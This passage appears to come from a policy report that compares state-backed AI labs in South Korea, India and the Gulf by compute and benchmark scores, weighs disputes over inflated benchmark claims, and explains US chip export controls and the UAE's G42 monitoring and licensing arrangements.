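| Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 B200s for 180 days at 40% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimated by Epoch AI | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
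| Grok 4 (2025), estimated by Epoch AI | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 35,000 GB300s for 180 days at 40% | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

Even at 40 percent utilisation, a Korean team would need about 18 years to match Epoch's figure for Grok 4's training compute, and the leading models of late 2026 have probably used more than that. Humain's chips could do it in half a year. By this measure, Saudi Arabia is much closer to the frontier than South Korea, but the Gulf companies rent out most of their chips, and no Gulf lab has announced a training run close to this size.

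Training computation is also a poor guide to how good a model is. Falcon 180B took nearly four times as much as Motif 3, yet few people would now choose Falcon for the same work. Methods have improved since 2023, so developers get far more ability from the same amount of computation. Computation is more useful for judging what a lab could attempt next.

### How far to trust the claims

The best-known dispute over a state-backed lab's results concerns K2 Think, MBZUAI's early reasoning model. MBZUAI and G42 (2025) announced that the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed leading models 20 times its size. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich reported finding about half of the problems from one of the main mathematics tests in the model's training data.

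They also objected that K2 Think had three attempts at each question, with another model helping to choose the best answer, while its competitors had one. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, at least one of three attempts will be right 94 percent of the time, so a perfect chooser would raise its score from 60 to 94 without any change to the model. In the critics' own tests, K2 Think did no better than other open models of its size. ETH Zurich helps build Apertus, which might be seen as a competitor, but K2 Think's training data were public, so anyone could repeat the search for overlapping problems.

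MBZUAI's later claims deserve similar caution. In January, MBZUAI (2026) and its partners called K2-V2 "frontier-class", but it scores 14 on the index, well below the 22 that K-EXAONE, a model of about the same age, scores on the same version. The Technology Innovation Institute's figures for Falcon H1R 7B are harder to judge. Middle East AI News reports that the model scored 88.1 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, but the problems were public long before the institute trained it. The institute may have kept them out of its training data, but a score on newer problems would have been better evidence.

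In South Korea, people in the industry worried that one competitor had artificially raised its index score by working only on the items where it scored lowest, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Artificial Analysis found no systematic memorisation, but that doesn't rule this out, because a developer can practise a type of question intensively without memorising any answers.

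Motif's results are uneven. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* compares the company's model with five others. The model has the highest score on a simulated banking service, 35.3, although the Chinese competitors include models several times its size. It also has the lowest score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Motif may have trained narrowly for the banking test, or it may have made a legitimate decision to concentrate on tasks that companies pay for.

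Later versions of the index provide a better check. Version 4.3 dropped the banking test and replaced the programming test on which Motif had done nearly as well as the best Chinese model in its table. Artificial Analysis also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 45 percent, partly to prevent gaming. If Motif's score had depended heavily on training for the old tests, it should have fallen further than those of similar models. Opper lists Motif 3 at 33.6 on what was probably this version, down 29 percent from 47. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model five times Motif's size, fell 32 percent, from 53 to 36. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, fell only 19 percent on the harder tests, but the similar falls for Motif and DeepSeek are decent evidence that most of Motif's ability is real.

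### Why the gap exists

The ministry mainly blames a lack of computing power. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet that chips were very scarce when the project began. He also said that Korean models have about 300 to 750 billion parameters, while the largest foreign ones have several trillion, Kim reports.

A shortage of chips can't explain why Motif's model scored 12 points higher than SK Telecom's and 16 points higher than LG's. Motif had fewer than 30 employees, had raised $17 million and had the use of 768 B200s, according to Kan and colleagues. They estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices. SK Telecom and LG had comparable public support and belong to two of the country's largest business groups.

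Model size does not explain the gap either, since Qwen 3.8 27B has fewer than a tenth as many parameters as Motif 3 but scored five points higher. Developers often distil small models from larger ones, and Alibaba has a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8. If the small model learned from that one, producing it also required the computation used to train the large model, which a Korean start-up could not have afforded. Chinese labs have reached scores of 60 despite American limits on their chips, but they still have far more computing power than Motif.

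Staff numbers also explain little, given Motif's size, though skill may explain more. The government offered each of the original teams about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Motif grew out of Moreh, which makes software for AI computing, and wrote its own low-level code for running the chips. That must have helped it use a small number of them well.

A lack of data more plausibly explains the gap with the frontier in languages such as Santali than in Korean. The South Korean government spent about $45 million on books, news, broadcasts and other material and shared most of it among the first five teams, so unequal access to it cannot explain why Upstage did better than LG. The amount of training text doesn't determine performance on its own. Sarvam 105B trained on 12 trillion tokens and Motif 3 on 12.5 trillion, with roughly similar computation,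 but Motif scored 47 in August and Sarvam 18 in April. Those scores come from different versions of the test, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Motif's work after the first stage of training may matter more. It trained six specialist models by rewarding them for successful answers, and another for software engineering, then taught a single model to imitate all of them. Upstage has also improved quickly. Its previous commercial model, Solar Pro 3 from April, scored 14, while Solar Pro 4 scored 42 in August and raised the success rate on programming tasks from 12 to 57 percent. Such a large gain in four months probably owes a lot to better methods after the first stage of training.

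Both companies could learn from research that others had published. Motif's design adapts two techniques that DeepSeek had used earlier, a compressed form of attention and a way of predicting several tokens at once. The openness of Chinese labs has made it cheaper for other countries to build their own models, which helps programmes that want to depend less on foreign AI.

A late start is the weakest explanation for the gap. LG and SK Telecom had both trained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and Abu Dhabi was also early, with Falcon in 2023. Motif did start late, spinning off from Moreh in February 2025 and releasing its first model, with only 2.6 billion parameters, that June.

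Method and focus therefore seem to explain most of the difference between LG's 31 and Motif's 47. Closing the gap between Motif and the leaders is more likely to require larger-scale computing, both for the final training run and for the many experiments that improve the method. The team that made the best use of a few hundred chips is no longer in the competition, and South Korea's 10,000 new chips will help only if the winning team uses them well.

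### What a weaker model is good for

These models are capable enough for many useful tasks. Smartprix's *Sarvam AI Just Made India’s Most Credible Argument for Sovereign AI* describes a chatbot that Sarvam demonstrated on a basic keypad phone at its summit launch. The chatbot used the smaller of Sarvam's two models and switched between Hindi, Punjabi and Marathi. The demonstration was staged, but answering simple questions about a pension or a crop payment does not require a frontier model. In South Korea, SK Telecom has supplied A.X K1, its weaker first entry, for defence applications, according to Money Today.

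Cheaper models also make sense for large volumes of routine work. Solar Pro 4 costs $1.20 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.1. If a city government needed a million one-paragraph replies to letters, at 200 tokens per reply, the output would cost $240 with the Korean model and $10,000 with the American one. Someone would have to check a sample of the replies with either model.

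Long tasks are much riskier than short ones because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 50-step task without error about 60 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that falls to about 8 percent. A modest difference in reliability can therefore determine whether a model is usable for long tasks such as investigating a network intrusion.

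A ministry choosing a model for simple work also has to consider Chinese open-weight models. Qwen 3.8 27B outscored every Korean entry on the index in August and is small enough to run on a single large chip. A ministry that chose a Korean model instead would need a reason other than the score, such as better results on the ministry's own documents or a security rule against Chinese weights.

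## How US export rules decide who gets AI chips

South Korea's 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, Noetra's 27,500 and those for the first buildings of Stargate UAE all come from Nvidia, and American law applies to Nvidia's chips wherever they go. South Korea, Japan and India can buy them without an export licence, while Saudi Arabia needs one. The difference dates from October 2023, when BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, reused a list of countries it had drawn up to stop the spread of missiles.

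### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and other Asian firms build them into servers. A server on its way to Seoul may never enter the United States, but American law still covers it through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US export law to foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the rule applies only to particular combinations of products, destinations, users and uses. BIS wrote a version for AI chips in October 2022, aimed at China, and later extended it to the whole world.

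The law also applies to a chip after its sale. It covers re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within one country. A Korean data centre can buy Nvidia chips without a licence, but it needs one to send them to Shanghai or to hand them to a Chinese company's branch in Seoul.

Two penalties in 2026 show that US export rules can cover goods made or assembled abroad. In June, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and software. The subsidiaries' plants used equipment derived from American technology, so their products needed American licences. In February, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million after moving the assembly and testing of some chipmaking machines to South Korea. Their compliance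 staff thought that doing enough work in Korea would make the machines count as Korean, but that is a customs test, which export law does not use, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

### Which chips count

BIS ranks chips mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number it works on. Nvidia's B200 reaches about 2,250 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000. The older H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Both are far above 4,800, where the strictest category starts.

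| Code in the rules | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and some smaller ones that are very fast for their size |
| 3A090.b | Less powerful data-centre chips |
| 4A090 | Computers, such as servers, that contain these chips |
| Entries ending in ".z" | Products from other categories, such as encryption equipment, that contain them |

The last two rows stop a seller from avoiding the rules by putting a controlled chip inside something else.

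### Country groups and the Gulf

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups. South Korea, Japan and India are in A:5, one of the most favoured. The D groups list countries the US government has concerns about: D:1 covers national security, D:4 missile technology and D:5 arms embargoes. China is in D:5. A country can belong to several groups at once.

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to China. A year later the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, mainly to stop buyers from getting around the original controls. It left out countries that were also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in D:4 and in neither favoured group, so exporting the chips to them required a licence from November 2023.

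The missile list was a crude tool for this purpose, since a country's missile policy is weak evidence of who will use its data centres. But BIS would probably have wanted licences for the Gulf whatever list it used, because the region was planning very large clusters and had close business ties with China. Approval also takes time, and Miller & Chevalier found that BIS processed licence applications more slowly in 2025 and early 2026 than before.

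### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for the most powerful chips anywhere in the world and then exempted some buyers. It divided countries into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** was the United States' 18 closest partners, including South Korea and Japan, which faced almost no limits.
- **Tier 2** was most of the world, including India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS would normally approve sales there, but only up to a cap.
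- **Tier 3** was China and other countries of concern, where BIS would normally refuse.

A company in the second tier could get more chips if it met strict security standards and reported on its operations, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The standard national cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s or 22,000 B200s. Very small orders did not count towards it. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington later approved for Humain alone would have totalled at least 1.4 billion TPP. India's subsidised pool of about 38,000 chips, many of them weaker than an H200, might have fitted under a cap of that size, but private Indian buyers would have needed part of the allowance too.

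BIS presented this as offering countries and companies access in exchange for accepting security measures, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Many governments saw it as a ranking of their friendship with Washington. The ranking was odd because India was in the most favoured country group for ordinary sensitive goods but in the second tier for AI chips.

### A requirement that nobody enforced

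Most of the rule's obligations were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But the announcement could not legally repeal the rule, and the worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

The written export rules required a licence for the top category of chips in every country. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, says BIS enforced that requirement only for certain countries and companies. The countries were those in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. The companies were those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operated.

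Exporters were unsure whether the part on companies still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that it did, because it dated from 2023 and the Diffusion Rule had only moved it to another paragraph. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo therefore needed a licence to buy chips that a Japanese company there could buy without one.

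The arrangement was legally shaky. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, so Commerce should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it meant to use its discretion. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) expected little practical effect because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. Even so, a supplier to Japan or India was relying on a policy that officials could withdraw by issuing another press release.

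BIS finally removed the worldwide licence requirement on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US law therefore still applies to a chip in Seoul, even though nobody needed a licence to send it there.

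| Rules | South Korea and Japan | India | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Diffusion Rule as written | Almost no limits | Capped | Capped |
| As enforced since May 2025 | No licence | No licence | Licence, except for approved recipients in the UAE since July 2026 |

### How secure is the exemption?

Of India, South Korea and Japan, India gained most from the end of the Diffusion Rule, which would hardly have affected the other two, but none of the three has a permanent right to the chips. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS saw a high risk that controlled chips there would be diverted to people the rules are supposed to exclude. Singapore was included despite being in group A:6. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting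 the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The administration had considered a much broader rule. A draft leaked in early March 2026 would have required American approval for nearly all AI chip exports, giving Washington wide control over whether other countries could build AI data centres, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported. The conditions depended on the size of the order. Orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have had the lightest treatment, according to Fudan University. Foreign firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed government-to-government assurances, and for 200,000 or more, Washington might have asked for security guarantees or investment in American data centres (Republic World (2026)).

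South Korea's purchase for its frontier programme and Noetra's data centre would both have fallen in the range that required government assurances. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that the Korean government and several Korean companies would get more than 260,000 chips in total, so South Korea might also have faced the larger demand, depending on whether Washington counted chips by buyer or by country.

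Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March. A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine global dominance in AI with national security. The disagreement may not be over. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. American policy has changed direction several times in less than two years, and Noetra does not plan to switch on its chips until June 2028.

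### Selling the whole package

While deciding whom to restrict, the administration was also trying to increase AI exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting complete American AI systems, from the chips to the technical standards, to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted by Miller & Chevalier). An executive order that month required the Commerce Department to set up an export programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages for a country or region, and the government helps the groups it selects with financing and diplomacy. The companies still need any licence the export rules require.

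Such a package supplies chips along with a competitor to the state-backed lab. A ministry that buys American servers with an American model already running on them has less reason to pay for a national model. It could still use the servers to train one if the contract gives it enough control over them.

Members of Congress have mostly pushed for tighter rules. The House passed its bill on remote access in January 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would affect allied buyers as well as smugglers. The GAIN AI Act would have put American customers ahead of buyers in China and other embargoed countries. The Senate added it to the 2025 defence bill, but the final law did not include it.

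In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to about the level of the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies a similar idea by requiring the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American users. The rule gives no such protection to Korean or Japanese customers, who also compete with China for Nvidia's output.

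### Commercial dependence

Even a state-backed lab that needs no US export licence may have to wait for chips, because Nvidia decides whose orders to fill first and these labs are small customers. South Korea's frontier programme, for example, will buy at most a sixth as many chips as the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE can hold.

US permission to buy chips also doesn't guarantee that a buyer will get them. Humain's latest expansion plan is for fewer chips than Washington had already approved. A lack of money, electricity and customers is probably limiting Humain more than its licence is. India has no licence problem, and its officials say it has more chips than users.

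**Software** also ties labs to Nvidia. Most AI developers use tools that rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Switching to another make of chip means rewriting and testing the code that most affects speed, and small labs have few engineers who can do this. Motif, which grew out of a company that specialises in this work, is an exception.

Foreign-owned clouds create a different dependence. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon on Amazon's infrastructure, and Japan's first GENIAC subsidies paid for time on Google's. If the chips are in the United States, the lab needs no chip export, but it needs the cloud company's continued consent. The November rule may increase reliance on foreign-owned clouds in Southeast Asia and Brazil, because American-owned companies can still bring chips into the five newly listed countries without a licence if the exporter reports the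 shipments, while local competitors have to apply for one.

South Korea also has some power over the AI chip trade. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed next to the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in large quantities. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) opens with a possible $45 billion investment by SK Hynix in New York that had met resistance. Without Korean memory, Nvidia could deliver far fewer chips. Withholding it would almost certainly hurt South Korea's largest exporters, so Seoul and Washington have equally good reason to avoid a dispute.

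### Chips from other makers

The best evidence that a state-backed lab can train without Nvidia comes from Abu Dhabi. G42 and its partners trained the first Jais model in 2023 on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that Cerebras had built for G42 in California. But Cerebras is American and TSMC makes its wafer-sized processors, so the same export rules apply. Using Cerebras made G42 less dependent on Nvidia but not on the US government. India's use of AMD and Intel chips in its pool has the same effect.

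Japan has trained a language model on processors designed in Japan. In 2024 Fujitsu and several Japanese research institutions presented Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 380 billion tokens. They used 13,824 processors of the Fugaku supercomputer, which Fujitsu had designed for general scientific work. Together these had about the same peak speed as 83 Nvidia B200s. By the usual estimate, the training took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a twentieth of what Sarvam 105B needed. The project was an engineering success, but training on this hardware was not a way to reach the frontier. Preferred Networks, a Japanese company that designs AI chips, trained its PLaMo-100B model on Nvidia's.

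South Korea's Rebellions and FuriosaAI make chips mainly for running trained models. These chips are useful because a popular national chatbot could eventually need more computing to run than to train, but neither company has shown that its chips can train a model the size of SK Telecom's or LG's. American law may also restrict their chips, which are made in advanced factories that use American equipment. BIS requires such factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

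Huawei's Ascend chips are the strongest technical alternative from outside the United States. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a model of 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of them, so they can handle large training runs. No lab in the Gulf, South Korea, Japan or India appears to have trained its main model on them. One reason is the legal risk, which labs hoping to receive Nvidia chips are unlikely to take lightly. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology without permission. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to its blacklist, the Entity List, for training certain models for Chinese firms, even if they broke no export rule.

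### Should Washington use chips as leverage over allies?

Supporters of conditions on chip exports argue that chips are scarce and dangerous in the wrong hands, so the seller can reasonably ask how the buyer will guard them. Licensing lets the US government insist on security checks before delivery, when the buyer most wants to agree. Withholding chips is also a gentler form of pressure than cutting off a model. The June 2026 order on Anthropic took effect at once, whereas a country that loses access to new chips can keep using its existing ones for years.

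Chips give Washington less control than they seem to, because it can refuse new shipments but cannot easily recover chips it has already let through. If allies expect refusals, they will buy early, build up stocks and support other chipmakers. GAO notes that the Commerce Department called the Diffusion Rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" when it abandoned them.

The fear that allies will turn to Huawei is a weaker objection, at least for now. Allied labs have had good reasons to try other chips since 2023, but nearly all of them still train on American ones. Japanese and Korean designers would need years to catch up in chips for training AI models. Until then Washington has real leverage, though how long it lasts depends partly on what Washington demands. An ally can accept a condition that keeps chips away from Chinese military suppliers, because it benefits too. Requiring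 it to invest in American data centres before it may build its own is much closer to charging for access, and gives it the strongest reason to fund alternatives to American chips.

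## What Washington has required of the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Washington has publicly asked much more of the UAE than of Saudi Arabia, and has given it more in return. Since 2023 Abu Dhabi's G42 has removed its Chinese equipment, offered to let American officials monitor its chips, and held talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. In July 2026 G42 gained the right to buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence until April 2027. Saudi Arabia's Humain still needs a licence, and very little is public about the conditions attached.

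### Chinese equipment and partners

G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The American licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE took effect the same month. G42 also removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved work to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

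Microsoft said its investment in G42 was backed by a binding assurance agreement with the American and Emirati governments, the first of its kind. The agreement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology. The Biden administration supported the partnership, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, so Microsoft was in effect carrying out government policy.

Microsoft has a conflict of interest as G42's inspector. Its engineers can see far more of G42's systems than a visiting official could, but it is also a G42 shareholder, and reporting a serious breach would reduce the value of its investment. Microsoft's audit results are not public.

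Equipment is easier to check than business ties, because an inspector can see who made a server. Semafor reported that G42 had built its Emirati data centres entirely with Western hardware to rule out a Chinese back door. On business ties, according to TNW, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its ties to China.

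The condition also does not require the UAE to break with China entirely. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, said the UAE could follow American standards in computing, cloud services and chips while keeping its trade with China.

### Investment in the United States

In May 2025 the two governments agreed on the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* presents it as joint commitments to cooperate on critical technologies and protect them. The UAE's ambassador in Washington described "dual investments", including the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). In return, the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure.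 It repeated the promise in July 2026, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

The public statements do not define what counts as a match. The Standard's *Washington bets on UAE as its advanced AI outpost* quotes a promise from November 2025 that the Emirati build would be "fully mirrored in the United States". If that means building one gigawatt in the United States for every gigawatt in the UAE, and an American site costs as much per gigawatt as Stargate UAE, mirroring the whole campus would cost $150 billion.

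The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years, in energy, aviation, healthcare and other sectors as well as AI. The UAE Embassy says that Khaldoon Al Mubarak and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, have reviewed a progress report showing the UAE well ahead of its first-year targets. Those targets may be easy to meet, because Emirati funds were already large buyers of American assets. BIS put existing Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

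Investment does not directly stop Chinese entities from obtaining chips. At most, it gives the UAE more to lose if relations with Washington break down.

### American operators

Under the May 2025 plan, G42 would build the campus and American companies would help run it. For a while, Washington also kept G42 from owning the chips. In October 2025, Washington approved chip exports to the UAE, but only to American companies such as Oracle, Semafor reported, citing Bloomberg. G42 had received Nvidia chips under licences from the Biden administration, but its new applications were still pending.

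An American operator appeals to Washington because it decides who gets an account, and US courts have jurisdiction over its executives and assets. The condition is also easy to check at the point of sale, since the exporter ships only to a named American firm. It seriously restricted Abu Dhabi. G42 could provide land, buildings and electricity, but to train a large model on the newest chips, it would have had to rent them from a foreign company in its own country.

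G42 argued that its security was already good enough for it to own the chips. It also built up computing capacity in the United States and worked with other American chipmakers, including AMD and Qualcomm.

### The November 2025 approvals

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the announcement came hours after President Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum.

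The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so the two sides were probably still settling details when they announced the deal.

The quantities were small compared with the May framework, which TNW says permits up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. G42's allowance of 35,000 chips was 7 percent of that. At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's plans, those chips would need about 80 megawatts, or two-fifths of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. American companies presumably supply most of the rest.

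Humain announced its first shipment in December. Advanced American chips reached the UAE in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*.

### How G42's monitoring should work

G42 has described two systems for reassuring Washington. The Regulated Technology Environment is a set of security controls around the chips. The "common operating picture" would let American officials see where the chips are and who is using them.

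G42 says it developed the Regulated Technology Environment under the guidance of both governments, following principles from NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls. Customers, workers and visitors are screened, and G42 does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites. The computers run on separate systems from the cameras and cooling equipment, so an intruder who breaks into that equipment should not be able to reach a server. G42 also records activity continuously, which should show when a customer starts using far more computing than usual. Such an increase could mean the customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

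G42 announced the common operating picture later, in February 2026, as a contribution to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The company intends the system to verify each chip's location, show who controls the chip, and track its use down to individual tokens.

G42 has not published a technical design, but engineers have known ways to do parts of this. To check a chip's location, a trusted server nearby can send it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the reply time *t* limits the distance *d*:

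*d* ≤ *vt*/2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, would take at least 60 milliseconds to reply. The test fails if someone copies the key out of the chip.

A tamper-evident log could record how customers use the chips. For each job, the computer writes a record *r*ₙ and calculates a short fingerprint from that record and the previous fingerprint:

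*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

*H* is a function whose output, or fingerprint, changes completely if any part of its input changes. If American officials keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, G42 cannot alter an old record without their noticing, because the fingerprints would no longer match. But the log contains only what the computer writes into it, so officials can use it to prove which account ran a job without being able to tell that the account holder is a front for someone else.

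Officials differ, at least in their wording, on whether the second system exists yet. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Helberg praised it as a potential model for other large companies. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" a common operating picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it in the present tense, with every token tracked. The State Department's account is safer to rely on, because the embassy also wrote that the campus would bring 500 megawatts online in 2026, and G42 has finished buildings for 200.

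It is hard to judge how strict the monitoring is because no one has published which American agency sees the data, whether it sees customers' names or only totals, whether its staff may inspect a site without notice, or what happens after a breach. Helberg has called the framework voluntary, so G42 could change or end it unless an unpublished licence or contract obliges it to continue.

### The July 2026 rule

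On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5, alongside South Korea, Japan and India. Its stated reasons were mostly military, including the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connected the change to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy.

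Buyers in those three countries can buy AI chips without a licence. BIS did not want to allow this for everyone in the UAE, so it wrote an exception. The Federal Register text still requires a licence for chips going to the UAE unless the "ultimate consignee and all end users" are approved recipients. The ultimate consignee is whoever finally receives the shipment. If an approved company buys chips and hands them to an unapproved one, the second company needs a licence.

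The approved recipients fall into three classes:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees.
- **G42 and Core42**, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their approval has no expiry date.

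The American companies and the government agencies can also use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers other sensitive goods, but G42 and Core42 cannot. Oracle's Emirati subsidiary can therefore import thermal cameras to guard a data centre on easier terms than G42, the national champion.

Anyone else may ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, has 30 days to decide.

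Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) points out that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applies after approval. Anyone who supplies chips knowing that a customer will use them to train a model for Chinese military intelligence also needs a licence.

### Who needs a licence?

Suppose six Emirati organisations each want to buy a rack of GB300s for their own use in December 2026.

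| Buyer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A UAE ministry | No | The rule approves government agencies |
| G42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | The rule names it |
| MGX | Yes | BIS promises only to review its applications favourably |
| OpenAI's UAE subsidiary | No | OpenAI's approval covers its subsidiaries |
| A private start-up | Yes | It is on no list, though it may apply |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Unclear; probably not | Inference: it looks like a government agency, but the rule does not name it |

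The institute belongs to a council of the Abu Dhabi government, which is a reason to treat it as a government agency. But the rule refers to government agencies "of the UAE" without specifying whether that includes agencies of a single emirate. It also excludes grantees, and BIS might consider a research institute that depends on a council's funding to be one. A careful exporter would ask BIS before shipping. AI71, the company set up to sell the council's research, looks more like a state-owned corporation and so probably needs a licence.

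The rule extends approval to every subsidiary of the American companies, but for G42 it names only G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. Khazna, which builds the data centres, and Inception42, which sells OpenAI's products, may therefore need their own approval to receive chips directly.

### American ownership

In its introduction to the rule, BIS says that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to stay approved. Under the note attached to the list, however, their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note does not mention nationality, so on a literal reading G42 would lose its approval without that notice even if it had become a U.S. company.

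The rule does not define what counts as a US company, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes. It could be a company registered in Delaware with the same Emirati shareholders as before, one with a majority of American shareholders, or one that Americans actually control. Emirati officials have reportedly promised something close to the second, a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors" (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026).

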